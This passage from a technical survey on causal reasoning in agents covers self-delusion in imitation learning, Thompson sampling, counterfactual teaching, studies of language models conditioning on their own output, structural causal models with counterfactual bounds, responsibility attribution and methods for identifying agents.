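where ∝ means that the values still have to be divided by their sum. The model can learn from the results of its action in both cases. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. Only the factor P(a | θ) differs, and it is the source of the delusion. The belief update in a POMDP has the second form automatically, because a POMDP has no table for the action.

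The right update depends on the order of causes. If a host waited until the player had chosen and then put the prize in the chosen box, records of the game would look the same as the expert's, with each box chosen half the time and the prize always in the chosen box. But here the choice causes the prize to be there, so the player would be right to feel certain of winning.

One can also describe the error without mentioning interventions. The model uses the expert's table for a choice it made itself. The model picks each box with probability ½, wherever the prize is. If it used those probabilities for its action, ordinary conditioning would also leave its belief at one half. An agent that treats its actions as interventions gets the same answer without having to model its own decisions.

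Game theory has drawn a similar distinction for much longer. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 account of games with imperfect information, in which one player can make secret moves. A card player who cannot see how the cards were dealt must choose the same way in all situations that look the same to her. Her choice cannot depend on the hidden cards, so she cannot learn about them from it.

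Rats may make the distinction as well. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, discuss an experiment in which rats learned that a light was followed by a noise and also by food. Later the rats had a lever that made the noise, and they searched for food less eagerly after pressing it than when the noise came by itself. This makes sense if the light causes both the noise and the food, because the noise is evidence that the light has been on only if the rat didn't make it. Torresan and Baltieri caution that the result does not show that rats can intervene on purpose to bring something about.

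### Repeated choices and Thompson sampling

When an agent acts many times in the same task, each deluded inference affects the next choice. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that doesn't know which is best imitates the expert by sampling its next action from its prediction of the expert's choice. The table gives the agent's belief that the machine it has just played is the best one.

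| After the first play | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| A loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the agent conditions on its own choice as well as the result, a loss raises its belief that the machine is the best from 0.20 to 0.33. The choice multiplies the odds by 6, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best, and the loss then divides them by 3. Every play, won or lost, therefore raises the agent's belief that the machine it played is the best.

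Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Two of the three conditioning agents settled on a poor machine. One played it 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. The three intervening agents tried more machines at first and then mostly played the best one. Six runs are too few to test the difference between the methods, but the factor of 6 explains why the two conditioning agents got stuck.

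The intervening agent chooses its next action a′ with probability

P(a′ | do(past actions), past readings) = ∑ P(a′ | θ) P(θ | do(past actions), past readings)

summed over θ. This is a mixture, so the agent can sample from it in two steps. First it draws one hypothesis θ at random, with the probability that it currently assigns to it. Then it acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. This procedure is Thompson sampling, which many researchers use as a practical rule for balancing the exploration of new options against the use of known ones. Here it follows from imitating an expert and treating one's own past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues credit the idea to two papers that Ortega and Braun published in 2010, one of which proposes a Bayesian rule for adaptive control based on causal interventions.

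The resulting agent comes to behave like the expert under broad conditions, but it can fail when those conditions don't hold, as in the tiger problem. An expert who can see the tiger has no reason to listen, so an agent that imitates this expert by Thompson sampling never listens either. It picks a side at random, acts as if the tiger were there, and loses 45 on average. When it opens a door it finds out where the tiger was, but by then the tiger has moved. Treating its actions as interventions keeps the agent from believing that it knows where the tiger is, but does not make it look for information that the expert never needed.

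According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the harm done by conditioning also depends on how much of the evidence about θ comes from the expert's choices rather than from the world's responses. The worst case is an expert who always acts the same way for a given θ, in a world whose responses are noisy. In the slot machine example, if the expert played the best machine only 30% of the time, each play would multiply that machine's odds of being the best by about 1.7 instead of 6, and a losing play would count against the machine, as it should.

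If the readings reveal θ completely, the two updates agree. Ortega and colleagues expect this in many practical domains, where the observations are rich enough to identify the task. If the boxes were glass, the prize would be visible before the model chose, leaving nothing to infer from the choice.

### Training against self-delusion

The same error can arise in a language model that continues its own text, where the model's words are actions and the user's words are observations. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and, not knowing, guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in the training text have usually looked the name up, so the name is good evidence when they write it. The model may treat its own guess as the same kind of evidence and go on to defend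 it, although it made the name up.

Making the model larger or giving it more text of the same kind does not help, because its predictions of the people who wrote the text are already correct. Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training signal instead. During training, the agent predicts what an expert would do and samples an action from this prediction. Its own action, not the expert's, determines what happens next. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals the action ā that he would have taken, and the agent receives a penalty of −log P(ā). The agent doesn't keep the expert's answer, because that answer would reveal θ. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the penalty is based on an action that the agent did not take. For its predictions of sensor values, the agent receives an ordinary penalty based on what it observes.

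The method works because the agent chooses its actions without knowing θ. Averaged over all training episodes, the probability of each of its past actions is the same for every θ given the same history, so it cancels in the comparison between hypotheses. This leaves P(θ) multiplied by the probabilities of the readings, which is the intervening update. An agent that minimises its average penalty thus learns P(a′ | do(past actions), past readings) without being given a rule for interventions.

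Suppose the agent may open a second box after the first. If it opened box 1 and found a frog, the expert recommends box 2, and the agent learns to switch. A model trained only on the expert's games would have no examples of switching, since the expert never finds a frog.

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden task and can comment on whatever situation the agent gets into. Most training data, however, consist of finished records. Once the agent acts differently from the person in a record, that record no longer shows what would happen next. Another record that starts with the agent's action may come from a task with a different θ, so even a collection of every possible sequence would not solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from records alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the experts knew.

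With a language model, nobody can say in advance whether the user or the model will write a given word. The model would therefore have to learn two responses to each word, one for when it observes the word and one for when it writes the word itself. For a sequence of three words, with two possible words at each position, it would have to distinguish 64 histories instead of 8.

Douglas and colleagues study training the model further on the results of its own actions, a remedy that needs no expert. For the two boxes, half of the new records would contain a frog, and the model would learn to expect one half the time. Ordinary conditioning then gives the right answer, because the data reflect the model's own way of choosing instead of the expert's.

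One experiment tests this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code are always the same, and the last five are random in each game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so any of the last five switches they flip ends up in the correct position. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns from their games. It then plays by itself, and its failures become further training data.

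| Stage of training | Error in predicting success | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| After the experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| After its own games as well | 0.18 | 17.1% |

The error measures how far the model's prediction that the lock will open is from the truth. Further training removed most of this error but hardly changed how often the model solved the game. This is expected, because a more accurate estimate of success does not reveal the last five positions. A network of the same kind trained only on random play solved 0.05% of games, so training on the experts' games did help.

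Douglas and colleagues add a second form of the error, in which the model is mistaken about who is acting. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model trained on random players' games is asked for the move of a player who will win. Most winners in its training data began with a heart, because random players who begin with a diamond seldom choose two more. The model therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three, even though it would always go on to win if it did.

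Training the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. It begins with a diamond half the time after the first round, two thirds of the time after the second and four fifths after the third. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind approaches an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process with a limited number of steps, provided that the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability. When they tried it on noughts and crosses, the model's average score as first player rose from 0.71 to 0.83 in two rounds. Their measure of the underlying mismatch fell after the first round but rose after the second, which is consistent with the theory because it guarantees a decrease only in the long run.

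The theoretical results cover simple cases where a hidden fact matters for a single step, and the experiments use artificial games. Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

### Tests on language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at how language models respond to their own earlier output, though most were not designed to test for self-delusion. The closest parallel to the slot-machine example is *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which took short histories of play and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The models tended to choose whichever action appeared most often, even when its reward was low. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. The deluded agent in that example would behave this way, but so would a model that tends to copy what it has just read.

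Training can also make an agent that learns from its own actions explore too little. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot-machine problems lost less reward overall than before training, but they settled on a machine sooner and more often stopped playing the best one altogether. Within an episode, a model tended to play the best machine either nearly always or hardly ever.

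*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) asked models to reconsider their first answer, and compared those that could see it with those that could not. Seeing the answer made the models more confident in it and more likely to keep it, although they had learned nothing new. We would expect this if a model treats its own answer as evidence. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which self-delusion does not explain.

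On long tasks, a model's mistakes can lead it to make more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and found that asking a model to check its own work did not fully prevent it. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped considerably, but this works only if the model doesn't need the earlier ones. Possibly the model infers what kind of author wrote the text it is continuing, as with the random card players, and a text full of errors suggests a careless author. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the same study, self-conditioning occurs regardless of a model's size but disappears when the model reasons at length before it answers.

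In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence, written in the model's voice, claiming that its second choice was the correct move. This changed the model's preferred move every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence of similar form did not have this effect, so the content mattered. The model evidently treats statements in its own reasoning as evidence. But the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, so the experiment does not show how much a model's own guesses sway it.

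### Actions that are not clean interventions

So far, an action has meant an intervention on the variable A, the command the agent sends. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, objects that such interventions are often not very meaningful. A robot's commands set the currents in its motors, but the robot needs to know about things such as doors, cups and dominoes. It has to learn which sequences of commands change one of these things without changing the others. Causal models generally assume that someone has already chosen the variables and knows how to set them.

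Cohen instead starts with actions as functions that turn one state of the world into another. After the agent acts, a process runs and produces an outcome. In his main example, a robot arm arranges dominoes, then pushes one and waits for the rest to fall. A mechanism, in his terms, is a rule that predicts one part of the outcome from others and still holds under many other actions. For instance, "if this domino falls, so does the next" remains true when the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row, but not when it puts a barrier between the two. An action is a "surgical" intervention if it replaces one mechanism with a new one and leaves the others intact.

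By this standard, opening a door in the original tiger problem is not surgical, because it changes two mechanisms at once by determining the payoff and moving the tiger. One can still calculate P(s′ | do(a)), because the action variable itself has been set cleanly, but one cannot describe the action as setting only the payoff.

Some variables can be set in more than one way, and the effect depends on which way is used. Cohen cites total cholesterol, which combines two kinds with different effects on health. A doctor who lowers the total by 10% may have lowered either kind, so "do(total = 180)" has no definite effect. Specifying the exact change in the patient's body removes the ambiguity, but Cohen concedes that this is impractical for most scientific purposes.

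A single causal graph may also not be enough for an agent that can rearrange its surroundings. If the robot pushes the last domino in a row instead of the first, the dominoes fall in the opposite order and every arrow between them reverses. Cohen shows that his framework can represent any structural causal model, so it includes the usual theory as a special case. It does not provide a method for a robot to find suitable variables or learn to set them, and he notes that some systems may have no useful description of this kind.

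## Structural causal models and what would have happened

An agent that knows P(s′ | do(a)) can predict what an action will do on average, but it can't work out from this alone what a different action would have done on an occasion whose outcome it has already seen. Since 2018, researchers have answered such questions by turning the loop into a structural causal model, in which functions and noise terms replace the probability tables. The noise terms represent everything about an episode that the agent cannot influence. One can infer them from what happened, hold them fixed, and calculate what another action would have led to.

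Buesing and colleagues illustrate the gain with Alice, who had two job offers and accepted the one with the higher salary. A month later she knows her own company well and has heard more about the other. A structural causal model lets her use what she has learned to reconsider those same two companies, whereas a table of probabilities would let her predict only how such choices usually turn out.

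### From tables to functions

Any probability table can be rewritten as a function with a noise term N, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The function divides that range into one piece for each possible value, with length equal to the value's probability in the relevant row of the table, and returns the value whose piece contains N. Rewriting every table in the loop this way gives the following model, with an independent noise term for each variable at each step.

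| Variable | Function | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| First world state | W₀ = f₀(N) | The tiger is on the left if N is below 0.5 |
| Next world state | W′ = f(W, A, N) | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; after a door opens, it is on the left if N is below 0.5 |
| Sensor value | S′ = g(W′, A, N) | After listening, the growl comes from the tiger's side if N is below 0.85, and otherwise from the other side |
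| Memory state | M′ = h(M, A, S′, N) | The count goes up or down by one, without noise |
| Action | A = π(M, N) | The agent opens a door at a count of 2 or −2, without noise |

If all the noise terms are drawn at the start, the episode depends only on π, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Replacing π with another rule while keeping the same noise terms gives the episode that would have happened under the new rule.

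### Three steps to a counterfactual

Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left twice, opens the right-hand door and meets the tiger. Balke and Pearl described a procedure in 1994 for working out what would have happened if the agent had opened the left-hand door instead. Pearl calls its steps abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The tiger was on the right, so the first noise term was at least 0.5. Both growls came from the wrong side, so both hearing terms were at least 0.85.
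2. Change the action. The constant "open the left-hand door" replaces the agent's rule at that step.
3. Recompute the episode with the inferred noise. The tiger is still on the right, so the agent finds the treasure.

The agent would certainly have won if it had opened the left-hand door, although P(treasure | do(left)) is 0.5 for someone who knows nothing about the episode. Just before it chose, the agent would have given only a 0.03 probability that the treasure was behind that door. The counterfactual therefore does not show that the agent chose badly, because the decisive evidence arrived after the choice.

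Sometimes the episode reveals only part of the noise. Suppose the agent had listened once more before deciding, and then followed its usual rule. If the real episode ended when the door opened, nothing in it depended on the noise in a third hearing, so that noise keeps its original distribution. The tiger is on the right, so the third growl comes from the right with probability 0.85. If the agent continues to apply its rule to the growl count, it gets the treasure with probability 0.70. Someone who knew only about the two growls would have put that probability at 0.99.

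### Why the tables leave the answer open

In the tiger problem, the tiger's position and the choice of door fully determine the payoff. When the outcome also depends on chance after the action, the probability tables no longer determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose the outcome Y is a fair coin flip whether the agent chooses a = 0 or a = 1. Two different functions can produce this Y from a noise term N, which is also a fair coin flip.

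| Function | P(Y = 1 \| do(a = 0)) | P(Y = 1 \| do(a = 1)) | After a = 0 and Y = 1, what Y would have been with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = N | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y = N XOR a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a = 1 means taking a drug and Y = 1 means surviving, the drug does nothing under the first function. Under the second, it saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have survived. A clinical trial would find 50% survival in every group under either function. Nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it under the same noise, so no experiment can distinguish the two functions without measuring N.

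Lawyers and epidemiologists often ask for the probability of necessity. For a binary cause and effect that both occurred, this is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) repeats Pearl's finding that a causal Bayesian network generally gives only a range for this probability. For the coin, the range runs from 0 to 1.

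The same ambiguity arises with the robot in the corridor. It tries to go east, which works nine times out of ten, but this time it moves west. Two explanations can fit the same table and still imply different outcomes if it had tried to go west. If a crossed wire occasionally reverses a command, the robot would have moved east. If the floor occasionally carries the robot west whatever it does, it would have moved west.

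### Replaying past episodes

The ambiguity does not affect averages. Buesing and colleagues prove that if a model is correct, averaging its counterfactual predictions over recorded episodes gives the ordinary effect of the intervention. For example, an agent that opens the right-hand door without listening meets the tiger half the time. It would have found the treasure on the left in exactly those cases, so the average probability of finding it there is again 0.5. Since the result holds for every correct model, the two drugs also give the same average.

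With a perfect model, replaying past episodes is no better on average than simulating new ones. Buesing and colleagues expected replay to do better when the agent knows how the world responds to actions but has a poor model of the noise. They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, using a 10 × 10 grid with three boxes and three targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. An episode lasted 50 steps. At each step, every tile appeared empty with probability 0.9 regardless of what was on it, so the agent had to combine observations from tens of steps.

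Moves involve no chance, and the most important noise term is the starting layout. All real layouts were solvable, but solvability depends on the whole grid and is hard for a learned model to capture. Buesing and colleagues supplied the true rules for moves, readings and rewards, and trained neural networks only to generate layouts. One network generated them from scratch, while others inferred the layout of a recorded episode, in which the agent moved at random, from its first 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps.

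They then used the layouts to estimate the performance of three other policies, from almost perfect to almost random. Layouts generated from scratch were often unsolvable, so the estimates were far off. The error fell as the networks were given more of each episode, and layouts inferred from complete episodes gave accurate estimates. Importance sampling instead reweights recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Its relative error was above 0.8 for all three policies, because random play is too different from skilled play for reweighting to help.

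Their learning method, counterfactually-guided policy search, infers the layout behind each recorded episode and replays it ten times. The replays use a mixture of the current policy and a previously trained expert, whose share shrinks during training. The policy then shifts towards the moves made in high-scoring replays. The method learned better than a version that generated layouts from scratch and a version that inferred the layout from the first reading alone. It also beat a model-free method that used the same amount of real experience, but that method did not have the true rules.

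The networks that inferred layouts had access to the hidden state during training, which a robot in a real building would not have. Buesing and colleagues say that accurate inference of the noise is probably their most restrictive assumption. If the inference is wrong, the agent may blame its own action for a bad outcome that its surroundings caused, and so overestimate how well other actions would have worked.

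### Choosing one model

The compatible models disagree about individual cases, so conclusions about those cases need a further assumption. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) wanted to find patients for whom a learned treatment policy would have made a large difference, so that doctors could review their cases.

For a binary action and outcome, epidemiologists often assume monotonicity, which means that an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in any individual case. This assumption rules out a drug that saves some patients and kills others, and it narrows the probability of necessity to a single number. It also rules out the robot's crossed wire, even though the robot may have that fault.

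With more than two outcomes, even the order of the pieces of the noise range matters. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose state 2 occurred. With the pieces in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative action would have led to state 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same action would have led to state 4. The first result is odd, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

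Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here the factors are 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome either stays at 2 or changes to 4. With two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity.

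Stability does not say how often the outcome changes, so they also propose a specific function, the Gumbel-max model:

W′ = the state j with the largest value of log P(j | w, a) + gⱼ

Each gⱼ is an independent noise term with the standard Gumbel distribution, sampled as −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This construction reproduces any table of probabilities. Estimating a counterfactual involves drawing many sets of noise terms, keeping those that would have produced the observed state, and reusing them with the probabilities of the other action. In the example, the outcome would have stayed at 2 with probability 0.77 and changed to 4 with probability 0.23.

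Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracked heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and a fifth of the patients had diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A near-optimal policy with access to all the variables treated 1,000 patients. Oberst and Sontag then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records and learned a model and a new policy from the rest. The new policy was worse than the old one, but it scored higher under importance sampling, simulation with the learned model, and the average over counterfactuals.

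In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. One such patient had dangerously low glucose when the new policy would have stopped treatment. A doctor with the full chart would have noticed this, but the model could not detect it. By drawing attention to individual cases like this one, the method helped to find an error in the model, even though the counterfactuals were wrong.

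Critics object to what the Gumbel-max model implies in other cases. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an alternative action that leads only to states the original action could not have reached. The observed outcome then gives no information about the relevant noise terms, so the counterfactual probabilities are the same as those in the table. Over a long episode, the imagined path may diverge so far from the real one that the record no longer has any influence.

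Kazemi and colleagues therefore remove choices that lead to states the record no longer influences, either at every step or, more permissively, over several steps. In a grid world and in models of an epidemic and of sepsis, they still found optimal or nearly optimal alternatives. However, their method keeps the Gumbel-max model, which makes the noise terms for different states independent. Other models with the same tables could keep the two outcomes connected.

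### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing a model, one can calculate the range of answers that all compatible models allow. Let q be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and p the probability of some outcome under the alternative. Each outcome occupies a share of the noise, q and p respectively. The two shares overlap by at most the smaller of p and q, and by at least p + q − 1 if that is positive. Dividing by q gives

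max(0, p + q − 1) / q ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(p, q) / q

If the robot tried east and moved east, then p = q = 0.9, and the probability that it would have moved west had it tried west is between 0.89 and 1. If it tried east but moved west, then q = 0.1, and that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tables constrain this probability least when the outcome is surprising, and surprising outcomes are often the ones people want explained.

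The general method treats each value of the noise as a complete list of what would happen in every state under every action. The corridor, with four cells and two commands, has 4⁸ = 65,536 such lists. The method then searches for probabilities to assign to the lists that match the tables and make the counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible. This problem grows exponentially, but Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it always reduces to short formulas for a fully observed Markov decision process.

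Lally and colleagues keep counterfactual stability as an optional assumption and add another, counterfactual monotonicity. In one example, a process could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, the probabilities are 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that state 2 should not become more likely in the imagined case because it could have occurred and did not. Counterfactual monotonicity forbids such increases and leaves 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged. Without any assumptions, both probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. The data cannot test counterfactual monotonicity either.

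Lally and colleagues use the bounds to compute a policy that maximises the reward under the least favourable compatible model. The table compares this policy's average worst-case reward with that of a policy based on the Gumbel-max model, for 100 recorded episodes in each environment.

| Environment | Average width of the bounds | Worst case, policy from bounds | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
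| Grid world, less random | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, more random | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

A policy designed for the worst case should do better in this comparison, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average over compatible models, for instance after one sepsis episode that had ended badly. The widths show how little the tables determine when the world is noisy. The two assumptions reduce the widths only slightly, since dropping both raises the width in the more random grid world from 0.55 to 0.65.

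These bounds require exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extended them to probabilities estimated from data, each known only to lie within an interval. They tested the extension by bounding the value of a policy. In the less random grid world, the policy's true value was 333.

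| Transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| From 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
| From 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but most of it would remain even if we knew the probabilities exactly, because we would still not know the functions that produce them.

Lally and colleagues also look for the fewest action changes that would guarantee a given expected reward under all the remaining models. In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, changing one action let most of the imagined paths avoid the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so someone relying on it might blame a single action when correcting that action would not have been enough.

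### Responsibility among several agents

When several agents act in the same world, we may want to know whose actions caused an outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the conversion to several agents, each with its own sensor values, memory states and actions. In a decentralised POMDP, the agents share one world state, which each may see only in part.

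Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, and always does so unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Changing only the first action does not save the victim, because the assassin would then use his second chance. Saving him requires changing both actions, so the but-for test counts the assassin's failure to poison the water a second time as part of the cause of death.

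Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids this by allowing some actions to be held fixed as they actually happened. With the second action held at "no poison", the first alone caused the death. But the same device gives a strange result when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and the assassin, seeing this, poisons the wine instead. If the assassin's choice of the wine is held fixed, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of the death. In fact, the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

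Triantafyllou and colleagues handle both cases using the agents' memory states. They start with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same memory state at that point in the imagined episode as in the actual one. The other actions are contingencies, which must also change to prevent the outcome but do not count as causes. In the first story, the assassin's memory at the second chance would have been different, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In the second story, poisoning the wine is the only cause.

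They also revise Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of causes and contingencies. Under the original measure, an assassin gets a responsibility of 1 if he would have tried only once but 1/2 if he would have tried again, so greater determination lowers his responsibility. The revised measure leaves an agent's own contingencies out of the total, which gives 1 in both cases. It can also average over all the causes in which an agent took part.

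Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game. In most games with 12 actions, at least two actions counted as parts of causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition, even though the player's memory state would have been different. Correcting for the problems in both stories changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. All these definitions assume that the functions and the noise values are known. The experiments used the Gumbel-max model, and the researchers warn that a different model could change who counts as responsible.

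### What hidden states add

In a fully observed process, each recorded transition includes the states before and after it, so one can infer the noise separately for each step. With hidden states, one must also infer the sequence of states, and later readings can change what one should conclude about earlier steps. A counterfactual therefore uses the whole record, while the agent's belief state contains only what it knew at the time. Suppose the tiger agent hears one growl from the left and then two from the right, and never opens a door. After the first growl, it believes with probability 0.85 that the treasure is behind the right-hand door. Given all three growls, the probability that opening that door would have succeeded is 0.15.

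*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) calculates bounds for this harder case, where neither the hidden path nor the functions behind the tables are known. In its example, the question is whether patients who died would have survived under a different policy. For one recorded history, the probability of survival was always above 0.85. For another, the lower bounds were close to 0. The bounds were loose, but assumptions such as counterfactual stability made them much tighter. Simulating the new policy without the first of the three steps gives the same estimate for every history, and that estimate sometimes fell outside the bounds.

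| Work | World state | Functions behind the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Buesing and colleagues | Hidden from the agent, but available for training the model | Known |
| Oberst and Sontag, sepsis test | Treated as fully observed, although two variables are missing | Gumbel-max |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Fully observed | Gumbel-max |
| Lally and colleagues, both papers | Fully observed | All compatible models, within optional assumptions |
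| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Hidden from the agents, but known to whoever assigns responsibility | Assumed known; Gumbel-max in the experiments |
| *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* | Hidden | Bounds, with and without further assumptions |

A hidden state can also be a confounder, as when an agent's reasons for acting distort its record of what its actions do. The policy that treated the simulated sepsis patients had access to their glucose levels, so it presumably stopped treatment mainly when glucose was normal. If the records omit glucose, stopping treatment looks safer than it is. Bounds computed from such records would carry the same error, because they allow for every function that fits the tables but assume the tables are correct. Lally and colleagues leave unobserved confounding and partially observable environments to future work.

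## Finding agents, beliefs and world models in real systems

Whoever wrote the tiger problem decided which variable is the world and which is the memory, and that a count of 2 stands for a strong belief that the tiger is on the left. A bacterium or a trained neural network does not come with its variables labelled, so before applying the loop, a researcher has to decide whether there is an agent, which variables belong to it, and what its memory states mean. Most methods for doing this date from 2017 or later.

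### Where the agent ends

Biehl and Polani's two-process loop yields sensor values and actions only after someone has separated the memory from the world. Biehl's 2017 thesis starts earlier, with a large process in which no part is marked as memory or world, such as a grid of cells that switch one another on and off. A fixed group of cells would be a poor candidate for an agent, because living things move and replace their material. Biehl therefore looks for patterns, each of which specifies the values of certain cells at certain times. One example is the glider in the Game of Life, a shape of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

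A pattern counts as a single thing if its parts occur together more often than chance would predict, however one divides it. The measure is

ι = min log₂ [ P(pattern) / ∏ P(part) ], over all ways of dividing the pattern into parts

and it has to be positive. The pattern "tiger on the left, growl from the left" has probability 0.425, and each of its two parts has probability 0.5, so ι = log₂(0.425/0.25) ≈ 0.77 bits. If we add a coin toss in another room, splitting off the coin gives a ratio of 1, and ι falls to 0. A tiger with its growl is not an agent in the sense of the loop, so the criterion finds coherent things in general. Biehl uses separate definitions for whether such a thing perceives and acts.

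Another proposal uses Markov blankets. In a Bayesian network, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the blanket, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. Friston suggested in 2013 that a living thing is bounded by a blanket of sensory and active states, given which its internal states are independent of the external ones. The free energy principle builds on this boundary and treats the internal states as encoding beliefs about the external ones.

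An agent with memory generally has no such blanket at a single moment. Suppose two tiger agents have each just heard a growl on the left and are about to listen again. One has a count of 1 because this was the first growl it heard. The other has a count of 0 because it had already heard one on the right. Their sensor values and actions are the same, but the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The memory and the world are therefore still dependent given the current sensor value and action. In the unrolled graph, the blanket of Mₜ also contains the memory states before and after it and the next sensor value.

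Biehl, Pollock and Kanai showed in 2021 that papers on the free energy principle use non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket, and gave a counterexample to a step in the original argument. Bruineberg and others object that a blanket in Pearl's sense is part of a researcher's model, so identifying it with a physical boundary needs further argument. Every variable in a Bayesian network has a Markov blanket, so having one is also not evidence of agency.

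Rosas, Mediano and others proposed causal blankets in 2020 as an alternative. The method groups together pasts of the world that have the same effect on the agent's future, and pasts of the agent that have the same effect on the world's future. The first groups serve as sensor values and the second as actions. Biehl and Polani group states in much the same way, but causal blankets group whole histories, so the process need not be Markov or have settled into a steady state. However, any process divided in two has a causal blanket, wherever the division is made. The method describes what crosses a given boundary, so a researcher still needs a reason for drawing the boundary there.

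### Changing what the actions do

A system can have a clear boundary without being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on intervention. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The table gives the mouse's chance of finding the cheese and shows how the better choice changes with the circumstances.

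| Change | Chance of cheese, going left | Chance of cheese, going right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
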